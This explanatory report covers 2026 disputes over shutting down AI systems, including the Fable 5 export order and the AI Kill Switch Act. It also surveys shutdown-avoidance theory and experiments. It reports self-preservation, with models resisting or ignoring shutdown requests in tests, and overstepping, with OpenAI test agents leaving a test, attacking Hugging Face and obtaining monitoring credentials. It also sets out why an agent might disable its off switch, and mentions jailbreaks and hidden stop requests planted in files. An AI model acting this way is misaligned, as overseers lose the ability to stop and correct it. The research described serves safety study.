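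The technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic later gave the same task to eight other models, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, and reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that all of them could do it. Anthropic had a stake in that result, but Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the Amazon report after Anthropic gave it to her, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion. The public evidence on how serious the jailbreak was favours Anthropic, but it comes mostly from the company's side because the government disclosed no specific finding of its own.

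They also disagreed about what should trigger a withdrawal. Anthropic argued that no developer can make a model immune to every jailbreak, so withdrawing models over narrow ones would halt almost all new releases. An administration official told Axios that other models posed no comparable threat because they fell short of Mythos. Tolerating less risk with a more dangerous model is reasonable, but the jailbreak mattered only if it gave users access to the dangerous abilities, and the published tests suggest that it did not.

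A company can also comply first and argue afterwards, as people are expected to do with other emergency stops. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the commentator Zvi concludes that there was no real jailbreak, but he still thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down and that the White House needs the power to demand this in an emergency.

### An export control used as a stop

Bloomberg published the order on 16 June. It was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can use to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence to export something. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and that the rules did not require them to.

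The letter cited a rule on military intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China, and a law allowing interim controls on emerging technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the military intelligence rule fits the order poorly, because the order applied to foreign nationals from every country.

It is also doubtful that using Fable 5 counts as an export. Under the regulations, a company can make a "deemed export" to a foreign national inside the United States only by releasing controlled technology or its source code. A person who asks Fable 5 a question receives an answer but not the model's weights or code. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

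Commerce could reply that users can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The Harvard essay counters that experts can laboriously reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the regulations do not treat sharing that version with a foreign national as a deemed export.

Rozenshtein finds the government's case more plausible for some of the model's answers, because an answer containing information needed to build a controlled hacking tool may itself be controlled technology. That would justify blocking such answers, but a ban on all foreign use would also require evidence that Anthropic's filters were inadequate. Rozenshtein notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests lawmakers doubted that the existing rules covered it.

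The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the court may never have to decide the question.

### What Anthropic did before Fable 5 returned

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. According to Anthropic, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. If so, this is awkward for the government, because Kessler pointed to the same centre when members of Congress asked him who had assessed the danger before the order.

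Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models, report serious jailbreaks quickly and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It does not say that the government made these commitments conditions for lifting the order. Perez describes the return as conditional on evidence, which fits the sequence of events, but another developer could not learn from this what would be enough to end a similar order.

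Access to Mythos 5 came back first, for a list of approved organisations. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* quotes part of the letter, which extended the exemption to those organisations' foreign employees. The government could therefore restore access in stages, although the original order had led to a complete withdrawal.

Anthropic has since proposed that the industry score jailbreaks on four points: how much capability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily an attacker can use them, and how easily others can discover them. A shared scale could give officials a clearer threshold for ordering a system stopped. But companies that sell models would help write the scale, so a regulator would need to check the scores independently.

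### Stopping duties in Europe, Korea and California

Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found that only seven had binding requirements on stopping a system. None fully explained how different parties should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when the system may run again.

The EU AI Act divides responsibility for stopping a high-risk system between the company that supplies it and the organisation that uses it. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, lending and critical infrastructure. Article 14(4)(e) requires the supplier to design the system so that the people overseeing it can interrupt it and bring it to a safe state, but does not say when they should. Under Article 26(5), the organisation using the system must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities without undue delay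 if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, in most cases to December 2027 at the latest.

A separate provision, Article 93, is closer to what the US government did with Fable 5. It lets the Commission ask a supplier to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and the Commission can fine a supplier that does not comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on these models since August 2026. The Act provides for a dialogue with the supplier beforehand, which makes the process fairer but could slow it in an emergency.

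Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, which took effect in 2020, provides for an "emergency shutdown" of AI and other intelligent information services. Under Article 60, the head of a central government agency may request one to prevent urgent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the provider must comply unless it has a justifiable reason to refuse. The trigger is narrower than national security, but a dispute over whether the provider's reason is justifiable could delay the shutdown.

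California's SB 1047 would have barred developers from training a very large model until they could carry out a "full shutdown", which meant halting training and every copy of the model under their control, but not copies that other people had downloaded. Developers would also have had to describe in advance when they would use the shutdown and consider whether it could disrupt critical infrastructure. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, arguing that it focused on the size and cost of models rather than on how people used them.

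### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9917, according to U.S. House of Representatives records. Lieu argued that the federal government needed "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models, as quoted in Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*. The draft of 13 July, U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), has these main provisions:

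| Question | Answer in the draft |
|---|---|
| Which systems does it cover? | Those developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at cloud prices |
| Which companies? | Those that run such a system, offer it to others and took in at least $500 million from it the previous year |
| What must they be able to do? | Stop the model running, cut off all users or particular accounts, and shut the system down |
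| Who may order a stop? | The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the federal cybersecurity agency and consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence |
| What must a company do after an order? | Preserve the weights and operating data, notify users where practicable and confirm that it has complied |
| How can it appeal? | To the Secretary within 48 hours, or to a federal appeals court within 60 days |
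| What is the penalty for defying an order? | Up to $20 million a day |

The Secretary could order a stop only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. One kind is unintended behaviour by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage. The other three kinds require no such harm: interference with a lawful shutdown, concealment by the system from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

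Under these rules, the jailbreak alone would not have justified the order against Fable 5, because Amazon's researchers had found a weakness but no covered incident had occurred. The Secretary could not order an emergency stop on the basis of a risk alone, though the draft directs the Secretary to consider requiring companies to have milder measures ready for a credible risk, such as slowing a system or disabling one of its capabilities.

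It is less clear whether the bill would have covered OpenAI's agents. The draft excludes incidents during structured testing, and the agents were taking a test when they attacked Hugging Face. The government could argue that the exclusion ended when they left the test environment. OpenAI might reply that the research model behind most of the attack earned no revenue and was not available to customers, so the Act did not apply to it. The draft predates OpenAI's public disclosure by eight days, which may explain why it fits the case poorly.

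Its reporting deadline would also have come too late. A company has 15 days to report a covered incident after learning of it. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July, so its report would have been due on 4 August, three weeks after the attack ended.

The draft sets no expiry date for an order and no test for when a system may run again. An appeal does not suspend the order, so a company cannot use one to delay an urgent stop. If the Secretary fails to answer a company's petition within five days, the company loses the appeal and must go to court. A mistaken order could therefore last for weeks.

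Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* reports that the bill was still in committee in mid-September. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027. The same applies to S. 5417, a Senate bill that *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) cites among recent proposals for AI kill switches.

### Newsom's change of position and Britain's refusal

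On 18 September 2026, two years after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how California could require a kill switch. In *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, Kuang (2026) attributes the change to growing public alarm, including alarm over the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The order did not require companies to build anything.

The recommendations came out on 18 November. They would let state officials order the immediate shutdown of AI systems they consider dangerous, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). SB 1047 had left shutdown decisions mainly to developers, so this power would be considerably stronger. It would require new legislation, and because Newsom leaves office in early January 2027, a new governor would probably have to take up the proposal.

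The British government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September, according to *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026). The headline seems to imply that a British switch would offer little protection against superintelligent systems built in the United States. This is a fair point about a system whose weights and servers are abroad, but Britain could still cut off access at home or halt systems running in British data centres, which would help with some incidents.

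### The 2010 drilling moratorium

American courts have already considered how far the government can go when it halts a whole industry after one accident. In late May 2010, five weeks after the Deepwater Horizon exploded, the Interior Department suspended deepwater drilling for six months, stopping work on 33 exploratory wells in the Gulf of Mexico. The department told crews to continue to the first safe stopping point and then secure the well.

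Companies that served the rigs sued, and on 22 June a federal judge blocked the moratorium in *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar*. The judge accepted that the department could suspend drilling but found that it had not explained why one rig's failure meant that every deepwater rig was an immediate danger. The department's safety report had also implied that outside experts supported the moratorium, when they had reviewed only other recommendations. The department's inspector general later traced that impression to White House edits.

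An appeals court refused to put the ruling on hold. On 12 July the department replaced the moratorium with one based on the type of equipment a rig used instead of the depth of the water, and gave more evidence for it. The department lifted the second moratorium on 12 October, about seven weeks early. The same judge held the department in contempt for its response to the ruling, but the appeals court overturned that decision in 2012.

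A federal study estimated that the drilling suspension temporarily reduced employment along the Gulf by 8,000 to 12,000 jobs. Drilling did not resume immediately after the suspension was lifted, because companies first had to meet new safety rules. The department did not approve the first new permit for a type of well covered by the suspension until February 2011.

The judge blocked the first moratorium about 25 days after it began. That was early enough to help against a six-month halt, but Fable 5 was back in less than 19 days, so courts may be too slow to correct a short stop. The lawsuit still forced the government to give better reasons, which it largely avoided doing in its private letter to Anthropic.

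### Weighing a public power to stop AI systems

A company that stops its own model loses revenue and may fall behind competitors, while much of the harm from continuing can fall on other people. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall that companies have incentives not to use a kill switch even where one is easy to build. A public body does not lose sales when it orders a stop, and it can act for outsiders, such as Hugging Face, who have no control over the system harming them. Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe releases if the process is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

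Legal power to stop an AI system would help more with some harms than others. Perez had two language models from different laboratories independently classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. Nobody stopped the system in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents that remained after screening. Where a stop had been possible, what was missing in cases of economic and social harm was mostly somebody with the authority to order it, while in cases of physical harm and incidents involving agents it was mostly the technical means. The proportions are rough because they rest on AI models' judgements about what might have happened. They suggest that giving an official the power to halt an agent will do little unless somebody has also built a way to halt it.

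Officials also need to know what to stop. Feldgoise and colleagues write that an order has to fit the source of the incident, use the least disruptive measure that will end it, and go to whoever controls that measure. Officials could not have written such an order for the Hugging Face attack while its source was unknown. With Fable 5, the government knew which company to call, but its order was much broader than the reported problem.

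R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. Anthropic's control of access to Fable 5 served as one, so the order took effect within hours. The same order could not have recalled a model whose weights people had already downloaded.

The risk of political misuse is harder to dismiss after the Fable 5 withdrawal. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over an attempt to label it a supply chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the export order. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials complained about the company's attitude as well as its safeguards. One person familiar with the administration's thinking suggested the solution might be for everyone to feel "safe, secure and happy".

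This does not prove that the order was a punishment. Several companies had raised concerns, and officials had threatened export controls about two weeks earlier, after learning that Anthropic had let a foreign organisation with alleged links to the Chinese Communist Party use Mythos. But because the letter did not explain the specific danger, outsiders could not tell whether officials were responding to a real emergency or acting on a grudge.

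The order also put pressure on other developers. An executive order from 2 June had set up a voluntary system for sharing models with the government before release, expressly without creating a licensing requirement. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary system. OpenAI objected but delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request that summer. When officials can use a power without published criteria, they can influence companies without issuing an order.

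The AI Kill Switch Act lacks two safeguards that could let officials act as quickly as they need to without leaving them free to stop a model indefinitely. A law could allow an immediate order on limited evidence but make the order lapse after a few days unless an independent reviewer with access to classified material agreed to extend it. It could also require officials to publish what must change before the system runs again, as aviation regulators did for the 737 MAX.

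## Systems that may work against their own shutdown

A shutdown order can fail because someone has tampered with the shutdown mechanism. Perez describes the 2017 Triton case, in which attackers gained access to the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant.

A safety controller mainly compares measurements with limits and closes valves. Plants usually keep it separate from the computers that run the process, so that one fault does not disable both. But anyone who can change the controller's program can disable the emergency stop, even if every sensor and valve still works.

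The reliability formulas given earlier for reactor trips do not cover deliberate interference, because an attacker can disable both channels at once and choose when to do it. A second identical controller therefore adds little protection, and a successful test last month is weak evidence that the shutdown will work today.

Fail-safe design exposed the Triton malware because the controllers shut the plant down when they detected an internal fault. This protection only works for errors that the controllers detect, and more careful attackers might have caused none. An unexplained shutdown is therefore worth investigating before a restart, even if the plant looks healthy.

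The people who wrote Triton wanted to disable the shutdown system. AI researchers have long asked whether a machine could develop a reason to interfere with its own shutdown even if nobody gave it one.

### Why a machine might avoid shutdown

In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing suggested that people might keep intelligent machines subservient by turning off the power "at strategic moments". The usual objection comes from Steve Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that self-preservation is a useful step towards almost any goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell summarizes the argument as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". It applies even if the machine does not fear death or value its existence, as long as the machine pursues a goal and can predict that shutdown would leave the goal unfinished.

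Suppose a delivery robot earns one point for each parcel and has time to deliver 20 more. There is a 25% chance that its operator will switch it off before it starts, so if it leaves the switch alone, it will earn 15 points on average. If disabling the switch takes as long as delivering two parcels, the robot will earn 18 points by doing so. A robot that maximises points will therefore disable the switch, even though its instructions don't mention survival. If the remaining work would lose it points, the same reasoning would lead it to switch itself off. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which describes a set of small test environments for learning agents, calls the task of avoiding both results the "red button problem".

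*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes Alexander Turner and colleagues' more general version of the argument. In their example, an agent can enter one of two rooms, each of which offers further choices, or shut down permanently. Shutting down is best for some goals, but an option in one of the rooms is best for many more, because the rooms contain more possibilities. Turner and colleagues conjectured that agents that care enough about the distant future will therefore tend to avoid deactivation and gather resources.

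The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent may have many goals, including respect for what people want, and that staying on might help with one goal but harm the others. Thorstad is mainly concerned with cases where staying on would cause an existential catastrophe. Such a catastrophe would frustrate many goals, so an agent would need rather unusual ones to prefer staying on.

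Thorstad makes a related objection to a 2023 argument by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. They assume that training determines what an agent values in situations it has met, but not in new ones. For every set of values that favours shutdown in a new situation, they can then construct others, equally consistent with the training, that favour staying on. But trained models carry lessons over to new situations. In Thorstad's example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake. It might likewise learn to honour requests to stop.

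Counting possible goals is a poor guide to which goals training produces, but the basic argument still gives developers a reason not to assume that a capable agent will be indifferent to its off switch. Interference may also be a side effect of pursuing some other aim. For example, OpenAI's test agents obtained credentials for a monitoring tool while apparently trying to cheat on a test.

### The off-switch game

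One proposed remedy is to make the machine unsure what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analysed a game between a human and a robot whose only aim is to do what is best for the human. The robot is considering an action but does not know its value to the human, U. It can act at once without asking the human, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch.

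A human who always judges correctly allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting is then worth U or 0, whichever is larger. Writing E for the average over everything the robot thinks possible:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the value of deferring to the human, and the right side is the best the robot can do alone, by acting or by switching itself off. Deferring is never worse, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

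For example, suppose the robot thinks there is an 80% chance that the action is worth +10 and a 20% chance that it is worth −20:

Acting: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4

Deferring to a perfect judge: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

The off switch is worth 4 to the robot, because the human will use it in exactly the cases where the robot is mistaken. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, the calculation becomes:

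Deferring: 0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e

This is better than acting only when e is below one third:

| Human's error rate | Value of deferring | Robot's best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0 | Defer |
| 10% | 6.8 | Defer |
| 25% | 5.0 | Defer |
| 33.3% | 4.0 | Either |
| 50% | 2.0 | Act without asking |

Wrongly stopping good actions lowers the value of deferring to the human twice as much as missing bad ones at the same rate. If the human wrongly stops good actions with probability s and misses bad ones with probability m, deferring is worth 8 − 8s − 4m. A human who misses every bad action but never stops a good one leaves the robot with 4, the same as acting alone. If the human wrongly stops more than half of the good actions, the robot has a reason to disable the switch even if the human catches every bad one, much as spurious trips tempt staff to install a bypass.

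The robot's confidence also matters. If it were 99% sure that the action was good, acting would be worth 9.7, and deferring to a human with error rate e would be worth 9.9 − 10.1e. The robot would therefore defer only if the human erred less than about 2% of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a general formula for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Its incentive Δ to leave the switch alone is:

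Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, and π′ is how quickly that probability rises as the action gets better. Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first part is large when the robot is very uncertain and the human's choices track the action's real value. The second part is what the robot would expect to lose if the human overruled it at random. When Δ is negative, the robot does better by deciding alone. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which probably should not offer the toddler an off switch.

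A designer cannot solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that is far less certain about what people want than its evidence warrants will choose badly. The loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

The main objection to the off-switch game is that it assumes much of what designers are trying to achieve. In the game, the robot already wants what is best for the human and knows how uncertain it should be. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) points out that a real system might not value learning about people's preferences, or might doubt that it would learn the right ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that their robot can learn about U only from the human's decision, and that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself.

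*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the off-switch game to cases where the human and the machine each see only part of the situation. It proves that the machine may then have reason to disable its switch, even if the human is perfectly rational. The human can make a sensible decision that the machine's extra information shows to be wrong. The problem disappears if the human sees everything the machine sees, but this is hard to arrange with a system that works faster than people can read. The off-switch game is therefore least reassuring for machines that are confident, usually right and better informed than their operators, and these may be the machines it matters most to be able to stop.

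### Learning from interruptions

Stopping an agent during training can also teach it to avoid being stopped. In reinforcement learning, an agent gradually comes to favour the actions that have brought the most reward, and interruptions change the experience it learns from.

A hypothetical robot can cross a yard for a reward of 10 or take a longer route for a reward of 6. On half of its crossings, staff see a vehicle coming, take control and drive the robot back, so it earns nothing. If the robot values each route by the average reward it has received, it will value the yard at 5 and learn to take the longer route, avoiding the place where staff interrupt it.

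Two standard learning methods differ on this point. Sarsa estimates a move's value from what the agent actually does next, including any move that staff force on it, so it arrives at 5 for the yard. Q-learning uses the best thing the agent could do next, so its estimate stays at 10 even when the agent is driven back.

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, call an agent safely interruptible if, despite interruptions, it eventually learns the behaviour that would be best if they never happened again. Such an agent learns neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning already has this property and that a simple change gives it to Sarsa. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) states that the proof for Q-learning needs conditions on how the agent explores, and warns that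 interrupting some of a group of agents may change what the whole group learns.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) objects that the guarantee covers only particular algorithms and holds only in the limit of unlimited learning. Agents in use have had finite training, often with other algorithms. According to *AI Safety Gridworlds*, policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly, are not safely interruptible without changes. Developers commonly use such methods to train language models.

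The theorem also does not change the delivery robot's calculation. It keeps interruptions from distorting what an agent learns about its task, but an agent that understands from other evidence what an off switch does could still work out that disabling it would help. Orseau and Armstrong's result is more useful as advice to developers, who should check what an agent learns from being stopped if they stop it often during training.

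### Thornley's shutdown theorems

In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Thornley (2024) describes the problem of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems about why these requirements are hard to combine.

Thorstad sets out the six conditions behind the first theorem. In plain terms, the agent:

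1. ranks two options the same way whatever else is available;
2. has consistent rankings, so if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C;
3. prefers a higher chance of a better outcome;
4. does not care about shifting probability between outcomes it ranks equally;
5. plans ahead by predicting its own later choices;
6. does not care whether it has interfered with the button, only about what happens afterwards.

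Such an agent will reliably act to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers the future in which nobody presses it, and will reliably cause a press if it prefers the future in which someone does. Suppose the agent values continuing at 10 and shutdown at 0, and there is a 30% chance that someone will press the button. Leaving the button alone then has an expected value of 7. If the agent can cut the chance to 10%, interfering has an expected value of 9, and under the sixth condition the act of interfering does not lower that value.

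This result does not apply to an agent with no preference between the two futures, but the second theorem suggests that such agents are rare. For example, an agent might be exactly indifferent between a short run that produces three good reports and a long run that produces five. If either run improves even slightly, the agent will prefer it, which gives the agent a reason to resist shutdown if the long run improved or to seek shutdown if the short run did. A useful agent must notice small differences in the quality of its work, so it will seldom be exactly indifferent.

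The third theorem in *The Shutdown Problem* is that "patience trades off against shutdownability". Suppose an agent earns 1 point a day indefinitely and values each day's point at 90% of the previous day's. All its earnings after today are worth 9 points to it now, so it would give up as many as 9 to prevent a certain shutdown tonight. If it valued each day's point at 99% of the previous day's, it would give up as many as 99. Developers want patient agents for long projects, but these agents have the most to lose from being shut down.

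Thorstad's main objection is that the theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat something disgusting it has found in the street, but drops it when told to. A request to stop is evidence that continuing may be harmful, so it can change an agent's beliefs. An agent that cares about people's wishes will also not be indifferent to ignoring such a request, and so does not meet the sixth condition. Thornley replies that it would be hard to train an agent to be averse to manipulating its shutdown button. Thorstad thinks this training is needed only if the agent is already inclined to ignore people even in a catastrophe.

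The objection is sound as a point about the theorem, but it leaves developers with a training problem. A dog drops what it has found because someone taught it to, and the owner can usually check that it has. Developers would have to train a similarly reliable disposition into an AI system and use experiments, not a theorem, to find out whether it persists when the stakes are high and the system has a strong reason to continue.

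Thornley's proposed solution is an agent that has preferences only between runs of the same length. It tries to do good work in the time it has, but has no preference about how long that is. Thornley and colleagues have trained simple agents to behave this way in small grid worlds, where the agents collect coins and can prolong the game. The agents learned to choose almost at random between short and long games and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in each.

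Thorstad thinks Thornley's agent gives up too much reward. Suppose a short game yields one coin and a long game yields two. An ordinary agent prolongs the game and collects two, while Thornley's averages 1.5. If the long game yielded 100 coins, the ordinary agent would collect 100 and Thornley's would average 50.5. Some loss is unavoidable because the training deliberately removes the agent's motive to prolong the game. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how likely an ordinary agent is to resist shutdown.

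### An AI whose main goal is shutdown

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, proposes giving an AI system the primary goal of being shut down and a secondary goal of doing ordinary work. Unlike the agent Thornley wants, which will not cause its own shutdown, this system is meant to do so as soon as it becomes dangerously capable.

The system would run inside two barriers, with a simple shutdown button between them. Developers would make the outer barrier as strong as they could, and the inner one just strong enough that breaking through it would be a worrying sign. The system would prefer pressing the button to anything else, so it would shut itself down if it could reach the button. Otherwise it would help its users, which is its second preference. Conitzer compares this to a safety valve, which opens when the pressure gets too high.

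If a system's main goal is to be shut down, each dangerous ability it gains should give it a way to achieve that goal. For example, developers could set up a public web page that shuts the system down if anyone visits it. A system that gained unrestricted internet access, or learned to manipulate people into visiting the page, could then shut itself down immediately.

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposed systems whose only final goal is to be shut down, and Conitzer built on this idea. A well-known worry about both proposals is that the system might manipulate or threaten people into switching it off. Goldstein and Robinson argue that designers can overcome the problem of manipulation. Conitzer suggests making the button by far the easiest route to shutdown, and specifying that the system must shut down quickly and with little effect on the world.

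Conitzer also gives an informal proof that nobody would ever create a dangerous system, provided that four assumptions hold for every dangerous level of ability:

- A lower level of ability is enough to reach the button.
- Developers test a system between those two levels before they build a more powerful one.
- That system chooses to press the button immediately.
- Developers then stop building stronger systems.

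As Conitzer acknowledges, these are strong assumptions. The first is the main difficulty, because developers would have to think of every dangerous ability in advance, much as an automatic trip protects only against the conditions somebody thought to measure. The third could fail if training produced a system that only appeared to want shutdown, or one that put off pressing the button to finish its other work because earlier training had taught it to complete every task.

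The last assumption depends on people. A system that has just shut itself down is no use to its owner, who will be tempted to strengthen the inner barrier and try again. Salem's staff did not notice the first breaker failure and restarted their reactor within three days of it. A barrier that holds for years is also dangerous, because society might come to depend on a system that could still reach the button and shut itself down.

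Unlike the off-switch game, the proposal does not need a human to recognise the danger in time. Conitzer presents it as an addition to other safeguards. A missed ability would not necessarily defeat it, since the system might first acquire another that opened the way. But the proposal deliberately gives a system a strong goal that its users do not share, so a mistake in specifying that goal could create a new danger.

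### Experiments on shutdown resistance

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) tested whether thirteen models would continue an unfinished task after being warned that they were about to be shut down. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs.

Those rates come from runs in which the models had not been told to allow the shutdown. An instruction to comply reduced resistance to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction put shutdown above everything else. In a follow-up by researchers at Google DeepMind, three leading models stopped resisting once the instructions explained how to comply. Much of the resistance therefore seems to have come from models prioritizing their assigned task. This makes it less sinister but still a problem, since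 an operator in an emergency may not have time to find the right wording.

*The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower figure. The study put 21 AI agents into realistic office and service scenarios that contained no malicious request, and another model judged whether each agent did something harmful, such as deceiving someone or disclosing private data. In the scenarios built around a motive to resist shutdown or restrictions, the agents acted harmfully 15.8% of the time on average, compared with 20.9% across all scenarios. The rate was lower perhaps because developers have paid particular attention to shutdown in safety training.

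The two studies measured different things. Schlatter and colleagues counted runs in which a model kept working despite the shutdown, and the high figures are for three models in one task. Chen and colleagues counted harmful actions of many kinds and averaged them over 21 agents. An agent that leaked a customer's data in one of their shutdown scenarios would count towards the 15.8% even if it had never tried to avoid shutdown. The gap between the figures therefore does not show that resistance has declined or is rarer in realistic settings.

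Newer models have done better on a more direct test. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley (2026), interrupted seven recent models with a request to stop in the middle of a programming task. The requests ranged from a plain "stop now" to a notice that the task had been cancelled, and came at various points in 150 tasks and recorded sessions, for 63,000 tests in all. The models could check a digital signature to see whether a request came from their operator. They failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% in sessions recorded from real developers' work.

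Biyani and colleagues had earlier run a smaller version without the signature check. They also hid stop requests in files that the models read while working, where the right response was to ignore them. These are the results for the set of tasks with the most non-compliance:

| Model | Did not comply, signature check available | Did not comply, no signature check | Wrongly obeyed a hidden request |
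|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

A model that cannot check who sent a shutdown request risks either obeying false requests or ignoring genuine ones, like a sensor with a badly set limit. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely missed a genuine request but was easy to stop with a false one. Qwen 3.8 27B ignored every false request and nearly half of the genuine ones. A model may ignore an unsigned message because its developers trained it to distrust instructions of uncertain origin, not because it is trying to stay on. The signature check greatly reduced non-compliance for most models, which suggests that doubt about the sender explained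 much of it.

In the sessions recorded from developers' work, about 61% of the failures came after the model had checked the signature and learned that the request was genuine, so doubt about the request does not explain all of them. Some models said they wanted to finish or submit their work first. Kimi K3 took a warning that it had nearly used up its budget as a reason to hurry, although the same message told it to stop. Other failures were less worrying, including nearly a fifth of those in the developer sessions, where the model agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone.

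When they could check the signature, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 failed to comply in at most 0.3% of tests in any of the three settings. That upper limit is between the 1% failure rate of the single trip channel in the earlier example and the 0.11% rate of the pair with common-cause failures. But an average can hide a situation in which the stop is much less reliable. Qwen ignored 18.2% of plain requests to stop in the developer sessions, compared with 6.1% of all requests there.

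Failures can also be hard to notice. In 77% of the failures in tests without a signature check, the models went on with the task without refusing or asking for a delay. An operator who watched only for refusals would have missed most of these failures.

The models may have behaved better because they recognised that they were being tested. Two other AI models, acting as judges, rated the standard programming tasks as very likely to be tests even before the stop request appeared. The judges rated the developer sessions about as natural as real use, and non-compliance was also low there, which makes this explanation somewhat less likely. Biyani and colleagues did not test models with harmful goals of their own, and they blocked the commands the models issued after a stop request, so those commands could do no damage.

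All of these requests also went to the model itself, so stopping depended on its response. An operator who can switch off the servers does not need the model to comply. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers build shutdown mechanisms outside an agent's reasoning, where the agent cannot tamper with them. Biyani and colleagues did not examine whether a model would try to prevent such a shutdown or discourage its operator from ordering one. A model that did either could still have passed their test.

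## Why emergency stops go unused: the cases compared

An operator who can switch off the servers does not need an AI model's cooperation, but someone still has to decide to switch them off. In most of the accidents described so far, people or instruments detected signs of trouble while there was still time to act. This table compares those accidents and adds the 2014 gas release at DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas. The times run from the first clear sign of trouble to either the stop or the worst of the harm, and several are approximate.

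| Case | Who noticed | Who could stop it | Cost of stopping | Time | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davis escalator | About 12 passers-by | Anyone | A short walk | 22 minutes | Nobody pressed the button; one died |
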